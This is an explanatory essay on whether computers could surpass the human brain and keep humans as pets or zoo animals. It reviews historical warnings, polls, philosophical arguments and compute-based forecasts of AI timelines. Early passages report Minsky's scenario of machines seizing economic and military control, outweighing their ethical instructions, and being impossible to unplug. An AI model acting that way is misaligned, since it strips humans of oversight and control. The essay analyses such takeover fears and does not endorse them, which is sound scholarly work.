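# Will computers surpass the human brain and keep people as if in a zoo? The arguments, the evidence and the uncertain date

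## The fear and the four claims inside it

The fear that machines will overtake the human brain, take control and keep people like animals is older than the electronic computer. Its best-known statement comes from Marvin Minsky, who helped to found artificial intelligence (AI), the branch of computing that tries to make machines do what takes intelligence in people. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, an article for *Life* magazine, the journalist Brad Darrach (1970) reported Minsky's view that if computers ever got control of a country's economy or its nuclear defences, people might never get it back and would survive only as long as the machines allowed. Minsky said, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets."

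In the article, the remark ends a chain of reasoning that starts from people's dependence on computers, though writers usually quote it alone. Darrach listed the telephone and power grids, the airlines, the mail and food distribution as systems that would break down if someone disconnected their computers. The AI experts he met expected people to hand over economic planning next, then military strategy, then the judgement of diplomats. Minsky and his colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology added that a computer that can program a computer would lead to one that can design a cleverer computer, and so on. Minsky feared that "the spiral could get out of control". He said that switching off a system that runs a whole economy is like cutting off its food supply, so pulling the plug would not help. Such a machine could be dangerous without hating people, if it rated its own efficiency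 above its ethical instructions. Many of the other researchers Darrach consulted thought Minsky's timetable too hopeful, but all of them expected the machine, and they thought it could also wipe out war and poverty.

The comparison with animals goes back at least to 1863, when the English novelist Samuel Butler sent a letter titled "Darwin among the Machines" to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. Butler applied the theory of evolution to machinery and concluded that people would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He thought people might live better that way than in the wild, but he ended the letter, which is at least half a joke, by urging war to the death against every machine. Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory, made nearly the same comparison in a 1987 interview with *Omni* magazine, when he pictured a time "when we will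 be to robots what dogs are to humans". TechRadar, in *Quote of the day by tech pioneer Claude Shannon*, interprets the dog as a symbol of companionship and loyalty rather than doom. In 2015 Elon Musk told the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson that people would be like a pet Labrador, if they were lucky.

In Brian Aldiss's story "Neanderthal Planet" (1969), the machines of a future Manhattan confine the remaining 19,940 people to a reserve. They find the people primitive and dull, and mostly ignore them unless someone wanders out. In September 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher at the AI company OpenAI, warned that people could lose their habitat to AI systems and become a protected curiosity, rather like zoo animals. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Researcher Claims Humanity Will Be Placed in 'Zoos' for 'Scientific Purposes'* (2026) uses "will" in its headline but "could" in its summary. The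 Irish Times' *The Future with Hannah Fry on BBC Two* (2026), a review of a television programme on machine learning, has the same idea in its headline but uses gorillas as the comparison.

People keep pets for company, fence reserves mostly to leave the animals inside alone, and run zoos for display and study. Comparing our future to each one implies a different guess about why a machine would bother with people.

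### What polls measure

The share of people who report this fear depends a good deal on the question. The Quinnipiac University Poll, in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), reported at the end of September 2026 that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat from AI to human survival. Two weeks earlier, about two-thirds of respondents in another poll had warned of a moderate risk, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). When YouGov asked about "a technology" without naming AI, a much smaller share of Americans, 41%, were very or somewhat concerned that one would end the human race, and 45% were not. The concerned share was similar, at 43%, among people who had ever worked in the technology industry.

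These questions are about extinction, but a poll from The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research comes closer to asking about control. About 8 in 10 U.S. adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). This shows what people want from the government, not what they expect to happen. Someone who gives an AI takeover one chance in a thousand can still think it extremely important to prevent one, just as people who expect no accident at a nuclear plant still want inspectors there.

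People have other worries about AI, too. Nearly as many respondents wanted the government to put protecting workers first. One of them, a truck driver in Minnesota, mentioned the film *Terminator*, in which robots try to kill everybody, but his main concern was that self-driving trucks would take his job. Quinnipiac's commentator, the computer scientist Brian O'Neill, noted that Americans worry much more about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that the public wants to slow the development of AI without stopping it.

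None of these figures measures how many people expect a zoo. Humanity would survive in a zoo, so a respondent who expected one could truthfully say that AI will not end the human race.

### Four separate claims

The fear combines four claims, and a person can accept some without the others. The possibility claim is that a machine can in principle surpass the human brain. The timing claim is that such machines will arrive soon, say within the lifetime of people now alive. The takeover claim is that these machines would take control from people. The keeping claim is that, once in control, they would keep people alive and dependent instead of killing them or putting them to work. Minsky's 1970 remarks include all four, with decreasing confidence. He had no doubt that machines could surpass the brain and expected this within years, he thought that people "may not" be able to control them, and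 he suggested that, at best, the machines might keep people as pets.

Gregory Stock, a biophysicist and writer, holds a very different mixture. Stock (2026), in *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, an extract from his book on the generation born after 2022, finds it plausible that within 200 years people might look like ants to a machine intelligence, which could dispose of them easily, even by accident. So he accepts the possibility, and he leaves the date open across two centuries. Yet he does not believe the doomsday stories. People are too useful to get rid of, on his account, and the machines have no need to enslave anyone, because people already bow to them. Nor is there a zoo in this picture: his people are servants, and willing ones. (One could reply that willing servants have lost control as surely as captives have. Stock's quarrel is with the idea that machines would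 have to seize it.)

Computers could also take control without surpassing the human brain in every respect. Some of the computer experts whom Darrach met doubted that circuits would ever reproduce the finer processes of the human mind, but still expected computers to become autonomous, with immense effects on society. These views are consistent, because a machine could end up in charge if nobody could run the economy without it.

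For the full fear to come true, though, several things have to happen together. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance of machines surpassing people by 2050, a 20% chance that such machines would take over, and a 10% chance that after a takeover they would keep people. The chance of all three is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 1%. That low figure is not very reassuring, because the same numbers give a 10% chance of takeover, and in nine-tenths of those cases something else happens to people, which may well be worse than being kept.

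### The terms

Much of the disagreement about these claims is about words, and "strong AI" causes the most confusion. In popular use it means a machine with general intelligence at or above the human level. The philosopher John Searle, who introduced the phrase in 1980, meant a program that really has a mind and understands, rather than only behaving as if it does. On Searle's view, a machine could outwit every general and banker alive and still understand nothing. It would then be strong AI only in the popular sense, but its lack of understanding would not help the people it had outwitted.

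Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that does most intellectual work at least as well as people, though definitions vary. In 1970, Minsky described to Darrach a machine with the general intelligence of an ordinary person. It would cope with Shakespeare, jokes and office politics, but also grease cars and get into fights, which requires a body. Many later definitions leave out physical work. Two forecasters who agree about the technology can therefore give dates decades apart, because one is predicting a machine that can do office work and the other a machine that can also mend a pipe.

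Surveys of AI researchers often ask instead about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A system that matched the best radiologist at ten times the cost would not qualify. Superintelligence is a still more advanced stage, an AI system far more capable than the best people, or than large organisations of people, at almost all intellectual tasks. The comparison with organisations matters because a machine better than any single chemist may still be much less capable than the chemical industry.

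A timeline is a forecast of when a stated level of AI will arrive, and the useful ones are probability distributions. A forecaster might give AGI a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 80% by 2100. Newspapers would report the median, "AGI in 2045", and leave out the 10% chance that it arrives by 2030 and the 20% chance that it arrives after 2100 or never.

Takeover means that AI systems gain control of the world's main decisions and resources in a way people cannot reverse. It need not be violent or sudden. A bank that lets software trade on its behalf has only delegated a decision, because it can take the decision back tomorrow. Minsky's worry about the plug was that a country might one day be unable to take back the decisions it had delegated.

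Zoo-like dependence means that people survive, perhaps in comfort, only because machines they cannot control provide for them. The definition requires both dependence and lack of control. City dwellers depend on a power grid to survive, but their dependence is not zoo-like because people run the grid. If machines ruled people but did not feed them, those people would be subjects or fugitives, and not much like animals in a zoo.

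### What the machines are

The systems behind the present debate are mostly large language models, which developers train instead of writing out rules as earlier programmers did. A model starts as a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers feed it a vast body of text, cut into short pieces. At each point in the text, the network assigns a probability to every piece that could come next. The training program then computes a penalty, normally the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the piece that actually comes next. A probability of one quarter gives a penalty of about 1.39, one half gives about 0.69, and one gives zero. The program then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this process over trillions of pieces of text.

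The resulting model can continue any text, but that alone doesn't make it useful. So developers train it further on examples of good answers, on people's ratings of its answers, and on mathematics or programming problems where software can check the answer. This training makes attempts that score well more probable. Nobody writes down the rules that the finished model follows. Developers choose the data and the scoring, then test the model to find out how it behaves.

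An AI agent is a model that can act because software connects it to tools and runs it in a loop. After a user sets a goal, the model produces an action, such as a web search or a command to run a program. The software carries out the action and returns the result to the model as input for the next one. This loop is an old idea. The robot in Darrach's article, whose makers at the Stanford Research Institute spelled its name Shakey, received a typed order to push a block off a platform. It found the platform, determined that it needed a ramp, pushed one into place and rolled up it. But programmers had supplied its methods in advance, and it recognized only about 100 words of English.

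### Which evidence bears on which claim

Polls measure how many people are worried, which is not evidence for or against any of the four claims. The question of possibility depends mostly on arguments about whether the brain does anything a computer could not, and whether a machine would need a mind in Searle's sense to outperform the brain. Tests of AI systems help a little, because they can show that a machine already has a particular skill.

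Argument alone cannot settle the timing. The evidence includes calculations of the brain's computing power, expert forecasts and their track record, trends in test results, and AI companies' assessments of how much AI is speeding up their own research. All of these measure or extrapolate ability. The takeover claim also depends on tendency, because a system might be able to take control but have no tendency to do so. Tendency has to be judged from theory about the goals that training produces, experiments that give AI agents the chance to disobey, and the record of what agents have done outside experiments.

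Of the four claims, the keeping claim has the least evidence for or against it. Nobody has observed a machine with people in its power. We can reason about what goals such a machine might have and what it would cost to provide for several billion people. We can also look at how people treat gorillas and dogs, but that analogy assumes machines would have motives like ours. Studies of people who rely on AI at work or for company measure only dependence, and the people in them can still switch the machine off.

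## Whether a machine could in principle surpass the human brain

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out the argument for possibility in numbered premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. He used it to begin a longer argument about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design ever better AI systems, but it doesn't depend on the rest. In simplified form it runs:

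1. The human brain is a physical system whose parts obey laws.
2. A machine can match what this system does, either by imitating its parts or by getting the same results another way.
3. Evolution did not stop at the highest intelligence that is physically possible.
4. So a machine can in principle surpass the human brain.

Every other organ of the body seems to be a machine in this sense, and it would be odd if the brain were the exception. Chalmers gives two reasons to think that an artificial machine could match it. The first is that a computer with enough power can simulate physical processes as closely as we like, so it could in principle simulate a brain in enough detail to roughly reproduce the person's behavior. Researchers call this brain emulation. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without using intelligence or foresight. Engineers have both, so they should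 be able to do the same in less time.

The world's roughly eight billion human brains show that intelligence can exist, however much luck evolution needed to produce it. If evolution needed a huge amount of luck, the argument from evolution is weaker, because another search for intelligence might take a long time. Intelligence might arise on only one planet in a billion billion, and that planet's inhabitants would still find that evolution had produced it. Chalmers lists luck among the ways to resist the argument, along with a history too complicated for anyone to repeat.

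Beyond a certain point, improving a brain emulation only makes it a more faithful copy, so emulation alone would match the brain but not surpass it. To go further, engineers need a method they can keep extending, and machine learning looks like one. If a training method produced a human-level system, its developers could improve the algorithm or train for longer, and there is no obvious reason for the gains to stop at the human level. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently reached an upper limit on intelligence. A human brain also has to fit through a birth canal and run on about 20 watts, limits that don't apply to a building full of computers.

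In a piece published by IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained that Chalmers, in a talk on this argument, refused to define its levels of intelligence. The published article defines human-level AI as at least as intelligent as an average person, and superintelligence as being as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. The idea is clear enough, though it would be hard to measure. The article attracted plenty of other criticism, and Chalmers (2012), in *The singularity*, replied to a symposium of 26 contributions.

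The older critics disagree about where the argument fails. The philosopher J. R. Lucas held that people are more than any machine. The physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus held that no computer could ever emulate human thought. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block argued that even a successful emulation might have no mind. Chalmers thinks the most important remaining objection is a strong form of dualism, in which the mind is not physical but still acts on the brain. He is sympathetic to some kinds of dualism about consciousness but sees little evidence for this one, though he does not consider the matter entirely settled.

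### What digital hardware adds

A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, by the usual round figure, while an ordinary processor runs about three billion cycles a second, or 15 million times as many. This ratio overstates the processor's advantage, because each cycle does only one small piece of arithmetic, tens of billions of neurons work at the same time, and a computer may need many operations to simulate a single firing.

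The comparison does show how slowly the brain carries out steps in sequence. In the half second a person might take to recognise a face, at most 200 × 0.5, or 100, firings can follow one another. So the brain must recognise the face in few steps, with a huge number of neurons working in parallel. A machine that did as much in parallel with faster parts could recognise it sooner.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose title refers to artificial superintelligence (ASI), lists speed as one of several advantages that digital systems have over people. They can take in and put out information much faster, and a current language model can read several books in seconds. With more computing power, they can do their internal processing faster or do more of it in parallel. Their working memory can be far larger. They can move from one computer to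 another, even while running. Their owners can copy them exactly, including everything they have learned, and the copies can share what they learn.

The ability to copy skills and share learning may matter more than raw speed. An experienced surgeon cannot transfer her skill directly, so the hospital has to spend years training her successor. If she were a program, the hospital could make a thousand copies of her within hours. Copies of a neural network can also pool their learning directly. Each copy calculates changes to its weights from its own experience, and then all of them apply the average. Sharing has limits, though, because a record of someone else's decisions may not be enough to learn how to make good ones.

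Genewein and colleagues name some disadvantages of machines too. The brain relies heavily on analogue computation, which could in principle need less energy than digital computation. They also discuss the computer scientist Neil Lawrence's argument that people have to think in deep abstractions because they can process far more information than they can take in or express. People build rich internal models to make the most of the little they can exchange. A machine that can exchange far more might never need such models, and so might never learn to build them. Training on human writing seems to give machines some of our abstractions anyway, but it is unclear whether it gives them enough.

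The report concludes that AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least if we count groups of AI systems working together. Most of the people who wrote it work for a company that is trying to build such systems, which is a reason for some caution. Software can be copied, but it is doubtful whether copying and speed add up to greater intelligence, because a million copies of a mediocre chemist might do more chemistry than one without doing it any better.

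A machine that surpassed the human brain would still have limits. No signal travels faster than light, and erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy. Many experiments on living things or economies have to run in real time, because no simulation of them is precise enough. Some problems have no practical solution by any method, and some have no solution at all. These limits apply to people as well as machines, and none of them is known to lie near the human level.

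### An ideal agent that no computer can run

Universal AI is a mathematical theory of the most intelligent agent possible. Marcus Hutter, who co-wrote *From AGI to ASI*, defined this agent and called it AIXI. After each action, AIXI receives an observation and a numerical reward, and it tries to collect as much reward as it can over time.

AIXI starts with no information about which world it is in, so it considers every world that a computer program could generate. It gives each a starting weight of 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates that world. A world with a 10-bit program therefore starts with 1,024 times the weight of a world with a 20-bit program. This is a precise version of the advice to prefer simple explanations. After each observation, AIXI updates the weights by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, so that worlds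 in which the observation was unlikely lose weight. Then it picks the action with the highest expected total reward, averaged across all the worlds according to their weights. It needs no separate instruction to explore, because the expected total includes any later reward that an experiment is likely to bring.

Hutter and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and another co-author of the report, used the same weights to define a measure of intelligence. An agent's score is the sum of its expected rewards in all the worlds, each multiplied by that world's 2^(−K). AIXI gets the highest possible score, though a specialist may beat it in a particular world.

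No computer can run AIXI. Finding the shortest program that generates some data requires knowing which shorter programs never finish, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine this. Programs can approximate AIXI, and some are certain to get closer with more computing power, but the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of it for each modest gain.

This supports the possibility claim by giving "more intelligent than any human" at least one exact meaning, under which humans are not the upper limit. If a person's score is below the maximum, as it surely is, then some approximation of AIXI with enough time and memory would beat it. But that could easily take more time and memory than the universe contains, so the theory doesn't establish whether a machine that people could build would outscore a person. It also assumes that the world is computable,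 which Penrose disputes, and an average over all computable worlds may be a poor guide to success in ours. Genewein and colleagues think the theory gives some support to the idea that today's training methods could go beyond the human level, because a network that learns to predict a vast amount of varied text is a crude approximation of AIXI's predictor. They call these arguments neither complete nor conclusive.

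### Gödel's theorem

Lucas's 1961 argument relies on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. For any consistent system of axioms, F, that is strong enough for arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list, Gödel showed how to construct a statement G that amounts to "F does not prove G". If F proved G, it would contradict itself, so F cannot prove G, and therefore G is true. Lucas argued that a computer is in effect such a system. It cannot prove its own G, but a mathematician who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true. He concluded that the mathematician is not that computer and, since the same reasoning works for any computer, that people are not computers.

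But Gödel's reasoning only shows the mathematician that if F is consistent, then G is true. F can prove that conditional too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent, and nobody has a way to know this for a system as complicated as a whole human mind. People also contradict themselves fairly often, and the theorem does not apply to inconsistent systems.

Penrose developed the argument and proposed that the brain uses quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Most scientists instead accept the unproven conjecture that a computer could simulate any finite physical process given enough time. Chalmers replies that even if the brain does use processes that no algorithm can reproduce, engineers may learn to build devices that use them too. Penrose's view would then rule out surpassing the brain with computers of the present kind, but not with every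 possible machine.

Even if people had this one advantage, it would be of little use to them, because a machine can run a power grid or win a war without proving its own Gödel statement.

### Understanding and skill

In his Chinese Room argument, Searle imagined himself locked in a room with an English rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and by following the rules he passes out answers as good as a native speaker's, though he doesn't understand a word. He concluded that a computer running the same program wouldn't understand Chinese either, because it would do only what he does. Block's example is a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to some length and looks up what to say next. It talks like an intelligent person, but few people would call it intelligent.

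Many philosophers answer Searle that the whole system understands Chinese, even though the man inside it doesn't. The possibility claim, as this report uses it, doesn't depend on who is right, because Searle assumes that the system's answers are perfect. Chalmers avoids the dispute by measuring intelligence wholly by behaviour, and he notes that machines with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious.

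The Chinese Room doesn't show that a machine without understanding must eventually make a mistake, because Searle never makes one in the thought experiment. A defender of Searle could still argue that such a machine must eventually fail in a situation its rulebook doesn't cover. That may be true, but it is a prediction about performance, which people can test.

Dreyfus's argument in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) was about performance. He was criticizing the AI of his day, whose programmers tried to write down human knowledge as rules. A good driver relies on her body and years of practice rather than on rules, and she notices what matters without first listing everything that doesn't. Programmers who try to capture this skill with a rule need another rule for when to apply it, and so on without end. Dreyfus was largely right about rule-based programs like Shakey's.

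Modern neural networks don't depend on written rules. As Chalmers points out, Dreyfus allowed that the brain might be a different type of mechanical system, such as a connectionist network, the ancestor of today's neural networks. The remaining part of the objection is that skill requires a body, and a model trained on text has no physical experience. If that is right, developers will have to give their systems real or simulated bodies, which would be slow and expensive. But bodies are physical too, so this makes the project harder without making it impossible.

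### Too complex to model

The more recent *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, by Landgrebe and Smith, argues that it is mathematically impossible for machines to emulate the human mind, as one of the book's endorsements puts it. A living brain is a complex system that draws energy from its surroundings, keeps changing its own structure, and behaves differently in each new context. They argue that no mathematics we have can adequately model such a system. Since a computer can only run what someone has expressed mathematically, they conclude that no computer can run a mind.

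They may well be right that nobody will ever predict in detail what a particular brain will do. Meteorologists cannot predict whether it will rain in a certain town on a certain afternoon next year, and the weather is simpler than a brain. But their simulations still produce realistic weather. A simulation of a person might likewise fail to predict her next sentence and yet talk as sensibly as she does.

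A machine also doesn't have to emulate a mind to beat it. Chess programs defeat every grandmaster, and nobody had to model a grandmaster to write them. Another endorsement credits the book with documenting basic aspects of language that seem intractable to computation, but language models now hold fluent conversations without anyone having supplied a mathematical theory of conversation. Landgrebe and Smith can answer that such systems only rearrange what was in their data and will fail when the world changes. If that is the real objection, it is about how well a trained system copes with novelty, and experiments can settle that better than mathematics can.

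### Too hard to learn

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, accept that human thought may be a form of computation, and that it may therefore be possible in principle to reproduce it. They deny that anyone could do so in practice by training on data, and they offer a proof. They quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor: "possible in principle bakes no bread".

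The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can use any machine learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Her data are perfect and pair situations with things a person might do in them. Her task is to find a program, no longer than some fixed length, that behaves in a human-like way slightly more often than chance. If 10 of the 1,000 possible behaviours in a situation are human-like, picking at random succeeds 1% of the time, so her program has to beat 1%. The margin may shrink as situations get more complicated, but no faster than one over some fixed power of their size. She also doesn't have to find such a program every time.

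van Rooij and colleagues conclude that even this undemanding task is intractable. More precisely, it is NP-hard, which means that it is at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a method that is always fast. The time that known methods need for such problems can explode with size. If it doubles with each added element, a problem of size 10 takes about a thousand steps and a problem of size 100 takes about 10^30. They infer that any AI system built within the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind.

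Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replies that the proof is about a different task. The proof starts from a problem already known to be intractable. You are given items, each labelled yes or no, and promised that either a short program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. You have to decide which is true. According to the proof, a machine able to do Dr. Ingenia's job could solve this problem too. But this follows only if the machine can learn from any data, including data from a code designed to be unbreakable. Dr. Ingenia only needs a machine that learns from human behaviour, which is far from arbitrary. A person playing chess, for instance, nearly always makes legal moves.

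Guerzhoy tests the proof by swapping in another task. If we replace "human behaviour" with "labelled photographs", the mathematics is unchanged, and the proof would also show that no machine can learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, which machines learned to do in 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones. The proof, or the way it translates the question into mathematics, must therefore be wrong.

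One way to repair the argument might be to claim that people can carry out almost any procedure in their heads, so their behaviour must include some patterns that are as hard to learn as a code. Guerzhoy doubts this, because working memory is small. People use pen and paper for long procedures, and if the data include what they wrote down, the pattern may become easy to learn. A successful repair would also need to define "human-like" exactly and allow for learning methods that happen to suit the problem, as certain networks suit images.

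Guerzhoy seems to me to be right that the published proof fails. He adds that he hasn't proved the opposite, and that learning from human behaviour might still turn out to be intractable. The wider dispute continues. *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, argues that AI researchers have a history of mistaking the systems they build for theories of cognition, or even for minds.

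Even a correct proof that machines cannot be human-like would not show that they cannot surpass humans. A machine could be very bad at imitating everyday human behavior and still be better than people at engineering, finance and war.

### Surpassing on what scale?

Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, argued in a 2017 essay that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase because intelligence has no single scale on which animals such as parrots, dolphins and squirrels could be ranked. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is less intelligent than people in other ways. Kelly sees human intelligence as one peculiar combination of many abilities, which evolved for survival on this planet. He expects engineers to build many other kinds of mind, some of which will think in ways that no animal does, just as aeroplanes fly in a way that no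 bird does. But he thinks none will be better than us at everything, because design always involves trade-offs and a tool that does many jobs does each of them less well than a specialised tool.

Chalmers anticipated this objection and restated his argument without the word "intelligence". He replaced it with particular abilities that we can compare between systems, such as the ability to write programs or to do science. We can restate the possibility claim in the same way, as the claim that machines could do better than people at each of a long list of tasks. The survey definition of high-level machine intelligence already takes this form. Kelly's squirrel is no threat to us because remembering acorns, unlike persuasion or weapons design, doesn't give one species power over another.

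Kelly's point about trade-offs is a good one, but it applies to a single machine. He notes that after 200 years of industry no one machine can beat an average person at every physical task, although machines as a class can beat people at each of them. Horses lost their work to the tractor, the lorry and the railway, even though no single machine could do everything a horse can do. A collection of specialist programs, with another program to pass each job to the right one, could replace people in the same way. Genewein and colleagues allow for this by counting millions of instances working in parallel as one superintelligence.

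Kelly also objects that computers are equivalent only if we ignore time. Any computer can in theory run any computation, but in practice the material greatly affects the speed, so thinking that is very human may need something very like human tissue. It would then be easier to make a human, which takes nine months. This is a serious objection to brain emulation as a practical plan, but not to machines that think in some other way, which Kelly expects.

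Kelly asks why human intelligence couldn't already be at or near the maximum. Winikoff (2017), an information scientist at the University of Otago, argues more carefully that we know human-level intelligence is possible because we have examples of it, but we have no example of superintelligence. Computation has limits, so quite possibly intelligence does too, and he compares these limits to the terminal velocity of someone who jumps out of a plane.

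The analogy with terminal velocity is fair, but it doesn't tell us where the limit is. Skydivers have a terminal velocity whether they fall flat or head-down, but it is considerably higher head-down. It is also hard to believe that humans are at the maximum on every dimension, since calculators already beat us at arithmetic. Even if no machine could ever have a better idea than the best human idea, a million copies of a machine that had such ideas a thousand times faster and shared everything they learned would still surpass any group of people we could put together. Chalmers would not call the extra speed intelligence, but the distinction would make little difference to people competing with the machines.

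### What "not theoretically impossible" establishes

None of these objections shows that a machine can't surpass the brain, and some of them don't try to. It might still be impossible, because Winikoff is right that nobody has seen a superintelligence, and the strong form of dualism might be true. But only someone completely certain of one of the objections could put the probability at zero. Suppose a philosopher is 90% sure that minds contain something no machine can reproduce, and that no machine could outperform people without it. She still has to leave up to 10% for the possibility that a machine will surpass us some day, and then decide how to spread that over the coming centuries.

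The argument that a machine could in principle surpass the human brain gives no basis for predicting when one will. A philosopher in ancient Athens could have argued from birds that something heavier than air could fly, but couldn't have worked out from this that the first powered aeroplane would fly in 1903. Chalmers used the phrase "before long" in his premises, but defined it as "within centuries". He thought human-level AI would more likely than not arrive before 2100, and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades of 2010. These guesses didn't come from his premises. He thought the main bottleneck was finding the right algorithms, and he knew that many earlier researchers had made confident predictions that proved wrong.

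## Dates calculated from the brain's computing power

Chalmers could not derive a date from his premises. The growth of computing power seems to offer one, because people have measured it for decades and it has been fairly regular. Forecasters first estimate how much computation the human brain does, then how much it would take to train a machine that can do what the brain does. They then extend the growth of computing power to find the year when it reaches the amount needed for training.

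Forecasters measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a format like scientific notation. They give a computer's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model.

### Moravec and Kurzweil

The roboticist Hans Moravec, in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, left out the second step. He began with the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue in the eye, because scientists understood its computations better than those of any other part of the brain. Assuming that the retina's job is to detect edges and motion, he estimated that it does 10^9 calculations a second, and arrived at 10^13 for the whole brain. He predicted that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010 and that strong AI, in the popular sense, should arrive around then.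 Yudkowsky (2021), who argues against this whole way of forecasting in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, grants that Moravec nearly got the hardware right, since supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, although strong AI did not arrive with them.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil extended the same sort of curve in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and expected machines to match human intelligence by 2029. He also devoted a chapter to software, while Moravec argued that computer power was "the pacing factor for AI", meaning that slow computers, not programmers, were holding back progress.

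Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defends Moravec's forecast in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021). He points out that most people in 1988 thought powerful AI was not remotely close. If it arrives around 2060, as he then expected, Moravec's guess of 2010 to 2020 was much better than theirs. The comparison is fair, but it shows only that Moravec was less wrong than people who had made no calculation.

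### How much computation is enough

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, paid for a much more thorough estimate. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts. He asked how many FLOP would be enough for a computer to do any cognitive task that a brain can do, rather than how many the brain performs, since neurons don't do floating-point arithmetic. Studying the brain might convince us that a certain number of FLOP is enough, but it wouldn't show how few a better-designed system could manage with.

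The method Carlsmith trusts most is to count signals between neurons. A brain has roughly 10^11 neurons and 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between them. He thinks an average neuron probably fires 0.1 to 1 times a second. Multiplying synapses by firings gives 10^13 to 10^15 signals across synapses per second. A simple model needs about 1 FLOP to work out what one signal does to the receiving neuron. Carlsmith allows up to 100 in case the real effect is more complicated, which gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

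The same range would allow 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron to compute when it fires. It plausibly covers learning as well, though he is less sure about that. The brain has other signals, such as chemical ones, but those he examined are slower, rarer, less precise or less clearly relevant to doing tasks, so he doubts they add much. His estimate could be too low, since one very detailed model of a single neuron would imply about 10^21 FLOP/s for the whole brain. It could also be too high, since a program might not have to model neurons one by one if they are noisy and redundant enough.

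Carlsmith also tried scaling up from tasks computers can already do. An image classifier called EfficientNet-B2 uses about 10^9 FLOP per picture. People recognise about ten images a second, so matching their speed takes 10^10 FLOP/s. His middle guess is that this task uses between 0.01% and 0.1% of the brain's capacity, and that the program would need 100 times as much computation to do it as well as a person. That gives 10^12 FLOP/s for the task and 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain. He calls the guesses "very made-up". Neural networks that imitate the retina give higher estimates for the brain, from 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s, but he gives them little weight.

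Erasing information takes energy, so an ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could do at most about 7 × 10^21 ordinary FLOP/s. This physical limit is only a rough ceiling, because the brain might compute in some way that erases less, but he thinks it unlikely that anyone would need to go above it. He only sketches a fourth method, based on how fast the brain moves information around. One attempt at it by someone else gave 10^14 or less, and another gave 10^16 to 3 × 10^17.

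In his summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), Carlsmith says it is more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, and puts the chance that a computer needs more than 10^21 at under 10%. He warns that he is not a neuroscientist and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures. For comparison, the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which cost about a billion dollars, already ran at 4 × 10^17 in 2020. A computer also needs enough memory. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich once ran a brain simulation whose synapses would have filled 10,000 terabytes. He didn't have that much memory, so his program regenerated the brain's anatomy at every time step.

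### From running a brain to training one

A computer as fast as a brain is useless without software. If that software is a neural network, it has to be trained, which takes far more computation than running it. Carlsmith notes that the image classifier ResNet-152 uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times as much.

The natural comparison for a training run is a person's upbringing. A generous allowance for childhood and youth is 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years. In that time a brain running at 10^13 FLOP/s would perform 10^22 operations, and one running at 10^17 FLOP/s would perform 10^26. If machines learned as efficiently as children do, a training run somewhere in this range should produce the equal of an adult.

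Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, released in 2023. That is near the top of the range. It estimates that Elon Musk's company xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, released in 2025. That is five times the highest figure in the range, but there is still no machine that people agree equals the brain.

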